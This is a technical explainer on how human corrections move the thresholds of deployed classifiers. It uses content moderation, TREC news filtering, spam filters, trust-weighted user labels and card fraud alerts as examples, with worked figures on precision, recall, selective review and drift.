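# How human corrections change the thresholds of deployed classifiers

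## How a correction becomes a changed threshold

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, suspicious and ordinary card payments, or harmful and harmless social media posts. In many classifiers, a model gives each item a higher score the more it resembles what the operator is looking for. The system then acts on every item whose score reaches a threshold, for example by hiding a post, blocking a payment or alerting staff. People review some of these decisions and record a correction when they disagree. Operators use these corrections to move the threshold or retrain the model.

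Corrections help show where a classifier goes wrong, but they usually come from a small, unrepresentative part of its decisions, and the people who make them have often seen the classifier's answer first. Adjusting a threshold to follow corrections can therefore move it away from where its operator would want it, even while the records improve.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Content moderation is a convenient example because some details of how it works are public. OpenAI offers a moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several harms, such as violence or harassment, and customers decide how to use the scores. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users. Bluesky gets scores for images from a commercial service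 called Hive, and its own open-source rules turn the scores into labels. An image with a self-harm score of 0.96 or more gets the self-harm label.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which 200 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.5, the system flags 300 posts, and 150 of those are harmful. The other 150 are harmless, so flagging them produces false positives. The 50 harmful posts that scored below 0.5 are false negatives, or misses. Google's machine learning course defines the usual measures from these counts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 150 of 300, or 50%. Recall is the share of all harmful posts that the system flagged, 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system flagged, 150 of 9,800, or about 1.5%.

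Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase misses. It usually raises precision too, but not always, according to an older page of Google's course. Precision can fall if the posts just above the old threshold are mostly harmful and the harmless ones score higher, because the classifier then stops flagging harmful posts while still flagging harmless ones.

Suppose reviewers on the invented platform check every flag, and a rule raises the threshold until they uphold 80% of flags. This sets the threshold at 0.7.

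| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 300 | 125 |
| Harmful posts among them | 150 | 100 |
| Overturns in the log | 150 | 25 |
| Harmful posts missed | 50 | 100 |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| All decisions that were right | 98.0% | 98.75% |

The move released 175 posts, of which 125 were harmless and 50 harmful. Overturns fell from 150 to 25 and missed harmful posts rose from 50 to 100, so total errors fell from 200 to 125. This is an improvement only if the operator considers a missed harmful post less than two and a half times as bad as a wrongly flagged one. The rule included no such weighting. The log shows the fall in overturns but not the rise in misses, because nobody reviews posts that the system did not flag.

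The last row of the table shows how accuracy can mislead. When harmful items are rare, a system can miss half of them and still get nearly every decision right. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures that large platforms reported to the European Union for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation.

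### Routes from correction to change

A correction may change only the item it concerns. Bluesky has a label for sexual themes in art, and the company says moderators mostly applied it when users appealed against an automatic label on their drawings. Relabeling a drawing corrects that post, but someone has to change the system for it to label later drawings more accurately.

The quickest way is for an operator to change the threshold by hand. *Predictive Maintenance in Building Facilities* (Bouabdallaoui, Lafhaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault detector for heating and ventilation equipment in a sports facility. Maintenance staff can report false alarms and undetected faults, but a machine learning specialist has to use those reports to build a new model, on a schedule. So the designers kept the alert threshold outside the model, as a setting the staff can change at once. Staff who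 are tired of false alarms can reduce them in a minute, but the resulting missed faults only show up later.

A rule can also move the threshold automatically, as on the invented platform. That rule used only flags. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes one that uses more than flags. The system passes familiar inputs to a model and sends unfamiliar ones to an expert, such as a brain scan showing a disease that was not in the model's training data. The rule is meant to limit the number of unfamiliar inputs that are mistakenly passed to the model. The paper calls this error a false positive, but for a system that flags unfamiliar inputs, it is a miss.

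1. At the start the system flags everything, and the expert labels everything.
2. Later the expert labels every flagged input and also a random share $p$ of the unflagged ones. In the experiments $p$ was 20%.
3. Each unfamiliar input that turns up in the random share counts $1/p$ times, here five times, because it stands for the ones nobody checked. This makes the estimated miss rate unbiased.
4. The system adds a safety margin, which shrinks as labels accumulate, and picks the threshold that flags least while keeping estimate plus margin at or below the limit, for instance 5%.

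In simulations with stable data, the rule kept the miss rate under 5%, while a version without the safety margin did not. But the system had to process about 1,770 inputs before it could start relaxing the threshold when unfamiliar inputs made up 20% of the stream, and about 14,170 when they made up 2.5%. The rule also requires more reviews. On the invented platform at threshold 0.7, checking 20% of the unflagged posts would add 1,975 reviews to the 125 for flagged posts, and would find roughly 20 of the 100 missed posts. The guarantee also assumes that the expert is always right and that the data do not change.

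Retraining takes longer and changes more of the model. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which users press a button to overwrite a wrong output and developers retrain the model with the new labels on a schedule, perhaps daily or whenever enough have come in. *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways developers can use feedback into changes to the training data, to the loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise) and to the model's parameters. In its example, an official wants a funding model to favour projects that serve more people. A developer could add or remove training examples, penalise the model for violating the wish, or allow only models that satisfy it, and each choice can produce a different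 model.

Retraining also changes the effective threshold, even when the number stays the same. The new model gives the same posts new scores, so a threshold of 0.5 now divides them differently. If the labels contain the old model's mistakes, retraining reinforces those mistakes, which is known as error amplification.

Finally, an operator can leave the model and threshold alone and add a layer on top that reverses some decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation system with some of the necessary parts. It keeps a library of past cases labeled by human moderators and classifies each new item by a vote among similar cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and is counted only if the new item meets it. Moderators audit samples of logged decisions, correct them and add them to the library in batches. When policy changes, they edit the affected cases, with no retraining. This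 system uses the library as the classifier, but an operator could instead place such a library behind an existing classifier and use it to cancel flags on items that resemble past mistakes. The advantage is that each correction affects only similar items. But a layer that only cancels flags cannot recover missed posts, so recall can only stay the same or fall.

### Sending only the middle to a person

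Human review is expensive, so many systems limit it with two thresholds. The system passes items that score below the lower threshold, acts on items at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out where to set the thresholds. If an item with score $p$ has probability $p$ of being harmful, the best automatic decision is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. A perfect reviewer would remove that chance of error, which is greatest at $p = 0.5$. To maximize overall correctness with a fixed number of reviews, the operator should therefore send reviewers the items with scores closest to 0.5. To maximize F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, the best range to review is generally lower.

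On the invented platform, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 would send 175 posts to reviewers, 50 of them harmful. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the system acts on 175 posts in total, 150 of them harmful. Precision is 86% and recall returns to 75%, which beats either single threshold in the table. This takes 175 reviews, compared with 300 for checking every flag at 0.5.

Muric and Minton state that the result depends on reviewers making no mistakes and on scores being calibrated, meaning that 95% of all items scored 0.95 are harmful. The invented platform's scores are not calibrated, because only 29% of the posts scored between 0.5 and 0.7 are harmful, while calibrated scores would imply 50% to 70%. An operator who read those scores as probabilities would put the review band in the wrong place.

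The bigger problem for corrections is that the 25 harmless posts above 0.7 and the 50 harmful ones below 0.5 now reach no reviewer. High-confidence errors therefore go uncorrected unless a user appeals or reports the post. Meta reduces this problem somewhat. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a borderline post that the company's classifier has removed may join the human review queue, depending on its type, its views and whether its score falls below a manually set threshold.

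### What corrections leave out

The most basic weakness of correction data is selective review, in which people check only some items, usually the flagged ones. Measuring how much this misses requires checking items at random. Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. They then judged 1,000 posts drawn at random and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22%. With only 27 harmful posts, the true recall could be a good deal higher or lower, but most of the missed posts had harms that moderators label by hand, such as rudeness and threats. Moderators had caught none of the 17 posts with such harms, while Bluesky's automatic pipeline had caught 6 of the 10 with harms it covers. Singh and colleagues point out that moderators mostly see what users report.

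They also examined why the automatic pipeline misses harmful posts, and found 36 missed posts among unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones. In 22 cases a relevant score lay between 0.55 and the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught the post, along with an unknown number of harmless ones. In the other 14, Bluesky's rules did not use the categories in which the image scored high. Overturned flags could not have revealed either problem. When reviewers see only flagged posts, raising the threshold also limits later corrections. Once the invented platform raises its threshold to 0.7, reviewers stop seeing posts between 0.5 and 0.7, and if that band later fills with harmful material, no correction will arrive to lower the threshold again.

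Reviewer influence is the effect of the classifier's output on the person checking it. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 were about 7% of all assisted assessments, which probably understates the effect of bad advice, since the 560 include cases where the advice was good.

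Even a modest influence on reviewers can cause a rule to set the wrong threshold. If reviewers on the invented platform wrongly uphold one false flag in five, a recorded precision of 80% means a true precision of 75%, and the rule stops too early when raising the threshold. Reviewer influence can therefore keep a threshold too low for its stated aim, while selective review hides the additional cases the classifier misses when the threshold rises. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel out.

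The remaining weakness is that operators count unreviewed decisions as correct. On the invented platform, this would give an accuracy of 98.5% at the lower threshold and 99.75% at the higher one. The apparent error rate would fall from 1.5% to 0.25%, while the true error rate would fall from 2% to 1.25%. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that European reporting rules permit this definition because they require platforms to report accuracy without specifying how to compute it. A platform that uses this definition can improve its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

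One proposal is to treat the number of overturned decisions as a minimum count of errors. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, provided the reversals were genuine admissions of error. This minimum holds no matter who appeals, but it is less informative if few people do, because it doesn't include errors among the removals nobody contested. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) gives the widely reported European figure that platforms overturned around 30% of 165 million contested moderation decisions. That percentage is not an estimate of how often moderation goes wrong overall, because people contest the decisions they think are mistaken.

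### Four kinds of drift

Corrections arrive over months and years, while other things change. People call all of these changes "drift", which causes confusion because they require different remedies.

The data can drift when users post different things or spammers change their wording. Vishwakarma and colleagues swapped the unfamiliar images for a different set halfway through their experiments. A rule that used all past labels was slow to adjust. A rule that used only recent labels adjusted faster, but because it had fewer labels, it could not get as close to the best threshold.

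Reviewers' standards can drift, as people who grade language model output have found. Reviewers' skill can also change. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a pool of fact-checkers working without AI help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy between two waves of experiments, and a form of AI assistance that had previously helped them no longer made a measurable difference.

The model can drift when its owner retrains or replaces it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns customers that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time". A threshold that a customer never changes could therefore start flagging a different set of posts. The threshold itself also drifts whenever an operator or a rule moves it, and many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody decided on.

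To tell these apart, an operator has to keep something constant. Running the old and new models on a reference set, a fixed collection of carefully labelled items, isolates a change in the model. Giving reviewers items they judged a year ago, without their old answers, isolates a change in the reviewers. A log of every threshold setting shows when the threshold changed. To detect a change in the data, the operator needs a random audit, an independent check of randomly drawn items, including ones the system did not flag.

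### When corrections become rarer

Many teams track the correction rate and treat a drop as good news. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that advise doctors, makes a falling override rate an explicit target, but separates doctors by capability. Fewer overrides by highly capable doctors should mean that the recommendations have improved, while fewer by less capable doctors should mean that those doctors are better supported. This is better than a single average, but it depends on capable doctors continuing to check as carefully as they did at the start.

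Evidence from software development gives some reason to doubt that. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for code written by AI agents rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The rise tracked each reviewer's own experience rather than the calendar date, so improvement in the agents does not explain it. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. These results don't measure whether the approved code was good, and some reviewers may have learned, correctly, which agent mistakes are harmless. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of the same kind of habituation, found the change in behaviour but no matching decline in the language of the reviews, so a manager who reads the comments for signs of fatigue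 might well see none.

The correction rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Suppose the threshold on the invented platform stays at 0.7 and the system still flags 125 posts, but reviewers now overturn 10 of them instead of 25. A second group of reviewers could judge the same 125 posts without seeing the scores or the first verdicts. If they find about 115 harmful posts, the flags have become more accurate. If they find only 100, the first reviewers have started to approve 15 false flags.

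## News and email filters corrected by their readers

Document filters are among the oldest classifiers whose thresholds change with human corrections. A reader describes a lasting interest, such as chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, and a program scores incoming news stories or journal abstracts and delivers those that score high enough. The reader then marks each delivered document as relevant or not. Around 2000, researchers studied such filters at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their systems scored documents with a now-dated method, matching weighted words, but they shared a statistical problem with any filter that learns only from the documents it delivers.

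### The TREC task and its cut-off

Under the rules in *Guidelines for the TREC 2002 Filtering Track* (Robertson and Callan, 2002), each system received a written description of a topic and three relevant stories. It then went through 723,141 Reuters news stories in date order and had to decide immediately whether to deliver each one. It received feedback on a story's relevance only if it had delivered that story, and it could not go back to a story it had passed over.

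The organisers simulated the readers by releasing a relevance judgment whenever a system delivered a story that assessors had already judged. Assessors had made more than 21,000 of these judgments in advance, and they judged another 42,000 documents after the systems had run (Robertson and Soboroff, 2002, *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report*). The two sets covered many stories that any given system had not delivered, so the organisers could estimate how much each system missed. The operator of a working filter usually has no judgments of undelivered stories.

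A system earned two points for each relevant story it delivered and lost one point for each irrelevant one. Undelivered stories counted for nothing. If a story has probability $p$ of being relevant, delivering it changes the score on average by

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

which is positive when $p > 1/3$. The best policy is therefore to deliver every story with more than a one-in-three chance of being relevant. Other weightings give other cut-offs. At nine points per relevant story, for example, the cut-off would be one in ten.

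Under TREC's scoring, the hypothetical platform did only slightly better by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, because 29% of the posts it released were harmful.

A system that never delivered anything would have scored zero, which was harder to beat than it sounds. Most adaptive systems beat it in 2002, and Robertson and Soboroff welcomed this. These systems also did about as well overall as systems that had trained on many more judgments but could not learn along the way, so the feedback was clearly useful.

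### Why delivered documents mislead

The one-in-three rule requires a probability, but a word-matching system produces a score. Callan (2002), in *Getting What You Want*, a report on filtering research for the US Air Force, points out that a score of 0.4732 may be very good for one topic and very bad for another. So the system has to learn from its reader's judgments which score corresponds to a probability of one in three for each topic.

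One way to set a filter's threshold is to model the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents separately. On many topics, the scores of relevant documents roughly follow a normal curve. Among high-scoring documents, the number of irrelevant ones falls roughly exponentially as the score rises. A system can use both curves and the overall share of relevant documents to calculate the probability of relevance at any score. An earlier method, by Arampatzis and colleagues, fitted the curves directly to the documents the reader had judged.

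The reader judges only documents that scored above the threshold, so the relevant documents among them have a higher mean score than all the relevant documents together. Callan gives an example from a collection of medical abstracts. The relevant documents on one topic had a mean score of 0.4343, but those that scored above a fixed threshold of 0.4435 had a mean of 0.4551. If the scores of all the relevant documents followed a normal curve with a mean of 0.4343, more than half of those documents would have scored too low for the reader to see them.

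A system that treats the delivered documents as representative of all documents will overestimate how high relevant documents score. It then treats documents scoring around 0.43 as unlikely to be relevant and sets its threshold too high. Later judgments come from an even narrower range of scores. This can happen even if the reader judges every delivered document correctly, so more careful reading would not help.

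### Zhang and Callan's correction

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Filtering Thresholds* (Zhang and Callan, 2001) proposes a remedy that includes the threshold in the model of how the data arose. Callan's report gives the full working.

1. Describe the high-scoring part of the stream with four numbers: the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the relevant documents' scores, the rate $\lambda$ at which irrelevant documents thin out above a minimum score $c$, and the share $q$ of documents that are relevant.
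2. For every delivered document, record its score $s_i$, the reader's verdict, and the threshold $\theta_i$ at the moment of delivery.
3. Calculate the probability that a document would pass that threshold, given the four numbers:

$$g(\theta_i) = q\,P(s > \theta_i \mid \text{relevant}) + (1-q)\,e^{-\lambda(\theta_i - c)}$$

4. Calculate how likely each observation was, given that the document passed. With $f$ as the normal curve, this is $q f(s_i)/g(\theta_i)$ for a relevant document and $(1-q)\lambda e^{-\lambda(s_i-c)}/g(\theta_i)$ for an irrelevant one.
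5. Search numerically for the values of $\mu$, $\sigma$, $\lambda$ and $q$ that make the whole set of observations most likely.
6. Set the new threshold at the score where the fitted curves give a one-in-three probability of relevance.

Dividing by $g$ removes the bias by comparing the data only with the part of the curve above the threshold. A mean of 0.4343 can then fit well even though no relevant document in the data scored below 0.4435, whereas without the division it would look like a poor fit. If the threshold let everything through, $g$ would equal 1 and the method would reduce to the uncorrected one. The method also needs a record of the threshold at each delivery, because the same score affects the estimate differently if the threshold was lower at the time.

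Callan compared the two methods on medical abstracts from 1988 to 1991, using 63 queries and 500 subject headings, and on *Financial Times* articles, using 50 topics. Both methods had to deliver at least about ten documents per topic.

| | Delivered per topic | Average score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical queries, uncorrected | 9.7 | 3.25 | 29% | 8.0% |
| Medical queries, corrected | 18.4 | 8.17 | 32% | 13.7% |
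| Medical headings, uncorrected | 11.8 | 4.28 | 39% | 4.6% |
| Medical headings, corrected | 27.9 | 13.10 | 34% | 6.8% |
| *Financial Times*, uncorrected | 10.4 | −0.21 | 17% | 16.7% |
| *Financial Times*, corrected | 12.3 | 0.84 | 26% | 19.3% |

On the medical queries, these averages imply about nine relevant documents per query with the correction and about four without it. The queries had 51 relevant documents on average, so even the corrected filter missed most of them. On the *Financial Times* articles, Callan considered the two methods' scores about equal. Most of those topics had such poor search terms that almost no threshold could have produced a positive score. But the uncorrected method found nothing relevant on 22 of the 50 topics, compared with 10 for the corrected method.

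The correction is only as accurate as the curves it assumes. The method did badly on topics built from Reuters' own news categories, for reasons Callan could not identify. In a follow-up, *The Bias Problem and Language Models in Adaptive Filtering*, Zhang and Callan (2001) found that the right choice of curves depended on the collection, and that the one-sided judgments biased the search terms a system learned as well as its threshold. The two biases are hard to correct together because changing the search terms changes every document's score. The main experiments avoided this problem by keeping the search terms fixed.

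Robertson (2002), in *Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering*, took a more cautious approach. His system at Microsoft Research converted scores to probabilities with a formula whose intercept and slope were estimated from older data. Feedback changed only the intercept. Robertson thought a slope estimated from the judged documents would be highly unreliable because they all came from the top end of the score range. Keeping the slope fixed limited how much the system could learn from feedback but protected it from a bad estimate.

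### When the corrections stop

Neither method in Callan's experiments worked well without the forced minimum. Early on, with only about two documents delivered, the estimated threshold could be so high that nothing more would pass. The reader would then have nothing to judge, so the threshold would stay where it was. The minimum prevented this by automatically lowering the threshold whenever deliveries for a topic fell behind. The uncorrected method relied on this constantly. It averaged 9.7 documents per medical query, close to the minimum, which suggests that the forced deliveries influenced its results more than the estimates did.

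Robertson noticed that a threshold set too low is easier to detect than one set too high. If the threshold is too low, the reader gets too many documents and soon complains. One that is too high delivers little or nothing, but a reader who gets no documents in the first month cannot tell whether the threshold is too high or there was nothing relevant to deliver.

His solution was to start with a low threshold and raise it. The possible thresholds were probabilities of 33%, 23%, 15%, 10% and so on down. The system began at whichever one it expected to deliver a chosen number of documents over the whole period, and moved up one step for each relevant document it found. Under TREC's scoring, delivering a document with a 23% chance of being relevant loses 0.31 points on average, and delivering one with a 10% chance loses 0.7, but the judgments on these documents may improve later decisions.

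Robertson tried different starting targets on the medical abstracts, and the best amount to spend varied a great deal:

| Documents the starting threshold aimed to deliver | Average score, medical queries | Average score, medical headings |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −2.37 | 49.55 |
| 200 | 6.81 | 49.31 |
| 100 | 9.69 | 46.53 |
| 60 | 10.22 | 42.56 |
| 30 | 10.75 | 40.10 |
| 15 | 11.41 | 39.53 |

For the queries, the best target was about 8 documents, with an average score of 11.49. Aiming for one document lowered the average by only 0.3 points, but one query then received nothing in the entire four-year period. For the subject headings, the highest target did best. The headings had about 250 relevant documents each, compared with about 50 for the queries, so finding out early where they were was more useful. Robertson thought this could not fully explain such a large difference in the best targets,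 and suggested that the quality of the initial query also mattered. An operator starting a new filter would not know the number of relevant documents or the quality of the initial query with any confidence.

The ladder tests only documents that score a little below the cut-off, so it misses relevant documents with very low scores. Random checks like those of Vishwakarma and colleagues can find such documents, and some card issuers let a few blocked payments through at random for the same reason. But random checks are very inefficient when relevant items are rare. The medical queries had 51 relevant documents among about 294,000, so a reader who checked a random 1% would read more than 2,900 abstracts and find an average of about 0.5 relevant ones.

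Callan also tried assuming that documents just below the threshold were irrelevant and training on them without asking anyone to judge them. In one experiment with newswire stories, the target precision was 40%. Training on judged documents alone gave an average precision of 38% per topic, but precision across all topics' pooled deliveries was only 13%, because the deliveries for a few topics included very many irrelevant stories. Adding the highest-scoring 5% of unjudged documents as irrelevant examples raised pooled precision to 37%. It also raised the per-topic average to 46%, above the target, but average recall fell from 38% to 28%.

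Callan thought that getting much more training data was worth the occasional wrong label. That seems reasonable for limiting poor results on the worst topics. It seems less suitable for finding the right threshold, because it amounts to training the filter on its own decisions. If the threshold is already too high, many of the documents just below it are relevant, and labelling them irrelevant helps to keep it too high.

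### Readers who make mistakes

The simulated readers at TREC were unusually dependable. They judged every delivered document for which a judgment existed, and their standard never changed. Even so, the 2002 results suggest that judgments may depend on who makes them. When assessors returned to the topics after the systems had run, they found more than fifty additional relevant documents in each of seven topics. Four of those seven had passed to a different assessor. Robertson and Soboroff suspected that these topics were less well judged than the others. The two assessors may also have used different standards of relevance.

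Spam filters depend on far more casual readers. Early tests gave these filters ideal feedback. In one version, described in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006), the filter received the correct answer immediately after each message. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (Sculley and Cormack, 2008) examined what happens when feedback is less reliable. Many kinds of filter were nearly perfect when they learned from accurate labels, but real users can be mistaken, inconsistent or malicious. A spammer with an email account, for instance, can report spam as legitimate. Sculley and Cormack showed that noisy feedback could harm the filters of the time or even break them, so a near-perfect test result was weak evidence of how well a filter would work with real users.

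Users may be less accurate than the filter they are correcting. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, found that labels from user feedback contained more errors than the output of the best filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source. A filter can learn the general pattern without copying each error because scattered mistakes tend to average out over many similar messages.

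Counting corrections can overstate a filter's error rate, because users make mistakes too. Suppose a filter is wrong about 1% of messages and users are wrong about 3%, independently of each other. Out of 10,000 messages, the filter and the users will disagree on about 394. The filter is right in 297 of those cases, so three-quarters of the corrections are mistakes, yet the filter appears to have an error rate of nearly 4%. Cormack and Kołcz thought it appropriate to train on such labels, errors included. Using them to judge whether a threshold is right is much riskier.

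*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studied messages that one person considers spam and another wants to receive. Two subscribers to the same shop's newsletter could push a shared threshold in opposite directions, and both would be right about their own inbox. Even an optimal shared filter does poorly on such mail. A shared filter caught up to 40% more spam when combined with a simple model of each user's preferences. An operator who averaged away users' conflicting corrections as noise would lose the information that made this improvement possible.

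### Learning whom to ignore

A system can try to give less weight to corrections from less reliable users. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposed doing this for email by basing each user's reputation on their past spam reports. The aim was to detect new spam campaigns early from trustworthy users' reports while resisting malicious reports. It is difficult to decide who is trustworthy when nobody knows the correct answers.

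In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2019), at the bank J.P. Morgan, tested a simple way of choosing which users' labels to retrain a workplace classifier on. The method was meant for teams such as support staff, whose incoming emails a classifier sorts by subject. Each document goes to only one person, so that person's label can't be compared with a colleague's. The system gave every user a trust score, the share of their labels that matched the classifier's. It then retrained the classifier only on labels from users whose score was above a fixed value or above the team's average.

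Lockhart and colleagues simulated users labeling two sets of real documents, about 2,300 newsgroup messages in four categories and about 6,100 Reuters articles in ten. Reliable users always gave the right label, "noisy" users picked one at random, and "confused" users made the same wrong substitutions every time. The researchers split the documents into ten batches, trained a classifier on the first, and retrained it as feedback came in on the others. They repeated each experiment 100 times with a team of five simulated users.

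One noisy user among five had almost no effect, even when the system trusted everyone. Filtering by trust score clearly helped only when four of the five were noisy, and then only on the Reuters articles. Part of the reason may be that someone choosing at random among four categories will agree with the classifier about 25% of the time, close to the experiment's 30% cut-off. With ten categories, chance agreement is only about 10%, so random users are easier to spot.

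A single confused user did much more damage, because repeating the same mistake does not average out. In this case, the system accepted corrections only from users with above-average trust scores. On the Reuters articles, this did as well as an ideal system that knew in advance which users were reliable. On the newsgroup messages, it usually helped but occasionally did worse than trusting everyone.

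Lockhart and colleagues traced that failure to the classifier's early mistakes. When the classifier was wrong, reliable users disagreed with it and their trust ratings fell, sometimes below the average. The system then stopped using corrections from the people who could have fixed its mistakes, and in some runs it never resumed. This is a serious weakness in any scheme that rates reviewers by their agreement with the system they are reviewing. In the experiments with noisy users, Lockhart and colleagues counted everyone as reliable for the first few batches. That rule might reduce the problem, but it would not help if the classifier went wrong later.

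### When silence is not agreement

In most workplaces, people correct a label only when they object to it. Someone who doesn't respond may have been too busy or may never have opened the message, but their silence is usually taken to mean that the label was right. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *SURF*, named after an algorithm for the "selective use of user feedback".

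SURF extends a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining labels from several people. The method starts with a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate how often each person confuses one category with another. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. This works well when people label independently. But if silence counts as agreement, busy people all appear to confirm the classifier's answers, including its wrong ones.

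SURF therefore estimates one more quantity for each user, the probability $\epsilon$ that the user is too busy to respond. Let $a$ be the current estimate of the probability that the classifier labelled an item correctly. SURF takes this as the chance that an attentive user would agree with the label. The chance of recording agreement, whether real or only silence, is then

$$\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)a.$$

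Suppose the classifier seems to be right about half the time, judging by other users' labels, but one user appears to agree with it on 80% of items. Ignored items count as agreement, so solving $\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)0.5 = 0.8$ gives $\epsilon = 0.6$, which means this user probably ignores about 60% of items. SURF therefore treats the user's apparent agreement as weak evidence but still gives substantial weight to their corrections.

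The test of SURF was even more artificial than the 2019 experiments. The true labels came from a standard set of handwritten digits, but the researchers simulated both the users and the classifier and chose their error rates. Each run had 1,000 items and a pool of 15 users, of whom 5, 10 or all 15 received each item. In one setting, the classifier was wrong half the time, users were wrong a quarter of the time, and five users received each item. When everyone responded, a majority vote recovered 97% of the true labels, while SURF and Dawid and Skene's method recovered all of them. When users were busy 40% of the time, SURF still recovered 97%, while the majority vote fell to 69% and Dawid and Skene's method to 67%.

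SURF did badly when the users were much less accurate than the classifier. In one setting, the classifier was right 75% of the time, the users were wrong 75% of the time, and all 15 users labelled every item, with nobody busy. SURF recovered only 58% of the true labels, fewer than the classifier alone got right. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that SURF may have estimated wrongly how busy the users were. Dawid and Skene's method recovered every label in the same setting because the simulated users made predictable mistakes, which a method can learn to reverse. Real users are unlikely to be so consistent, so the near-perfect figures are best read as a comparison between methods under ideal conditions.

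SURF also needs several people to receive the same item, as in a shared mailbox but not a personal one. It can use a lack of response only from people who had a chance to respond, so it cannot help with documents that a filter withholds.

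## Card fraud alerts checked by investigators

Companies that look for card fraud get corrections from investigators and cardholders. Investigators check the most suspicious payments, usually within a day, and cardholders dispute charges they don't recognise, often weeks later. Disputes reveal many of the frauds the system missed. But the two kinds of correction cover very different payments, and a firm that simply mixes them gets less accurate alerts.

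### A day's alerts

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on the one their industrial partner used.

1. When someone tries to pay, automatic checks and some hand-written rules refuse requests that are clearly suspect. Everything else goes through.
2. A model compares each authorised payment with the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and recent locations, and scores it by its estimated probability of fraud.
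3. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards and record the payments as genuine or fraudulent. If they find fraud, they block the card.
4. At the end of the day, the firm retrains the model with the new verdicts.
5. The remaining payments get their labels later. A disputed payment counts as fraud, and one that nobody has disputed after a set period, perhaps a month, counts as genuine.

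The default label in the last step has the same weakness as a busy email user's silence. If the cardholder overlooks a fraudulent payment, it enters the training data as genuine.

The number of alerts depends on how many calls the investigators can make. In the study they checked 100 cards a day, so the effective threshold was the hundredth-highest card score. It would rise on days with many suspicious payments and fall on days with few. Corrections could not change the number of alerts, but retraining on them changed which cards were checked.

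### Keeping the two kinds of label apart

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested their approach on two sets of online payments by European cardholders, one with 21.8 million payments from 2013–14 and the other with 54.8 million from 2014–15. About 0.2% of the payments in each set were fraudulent. The researchers replayed the records day by day and took the investigators' verdicts from the recorded labels, so the simulated investigators made no mistakes of their own. They assumed that all other labels arrived after exactly seven days.

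They trained one model only on the last 15 days of investigators' verdicts. They trained another on every payment from the eight most recent days for which all the labels had arrived. Both were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, here 100. The final score was a weighted average of the two models' fraud probabilities:

$$P(\text{fraud}) = \alpha P_{\text{verdicts}} + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{delayed}}, \quad \alpha = 0.5.$$

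For comparison, they trained a single model on both kinds of label pooled. They also trained an "ideal" model on the correct label for every payment in the past week, which no real firm could obtain.

| Training labels | Alert precision, 2013–14 | Alert precision, 2014–15 | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and delayed labels, separate models | 75% | 77% | 37 | 0.94 |
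| Verdicts only | 73% | 73% | 32 | 0.87 |
| All recent payments (ideal) | 58% | 63% | 30 | 0.96 |
| Verdicts and delayed labels, pooled | 54% | 61% | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 50% | 57% | 25 | 0.94 |

Alert precision here is measured by payment. Precision measured by card is lower because thieves often use a stolen card several times, but it is more useful because investigators work card by card. On an average day in 2014–15, 100 calls led to 37 compromised cards with separate models and 25 with the pooled model. AUC is the probability that a random fraud scores higher than a random genuine payment, so it measures how well a model ranks all payments, including those nobody would check.

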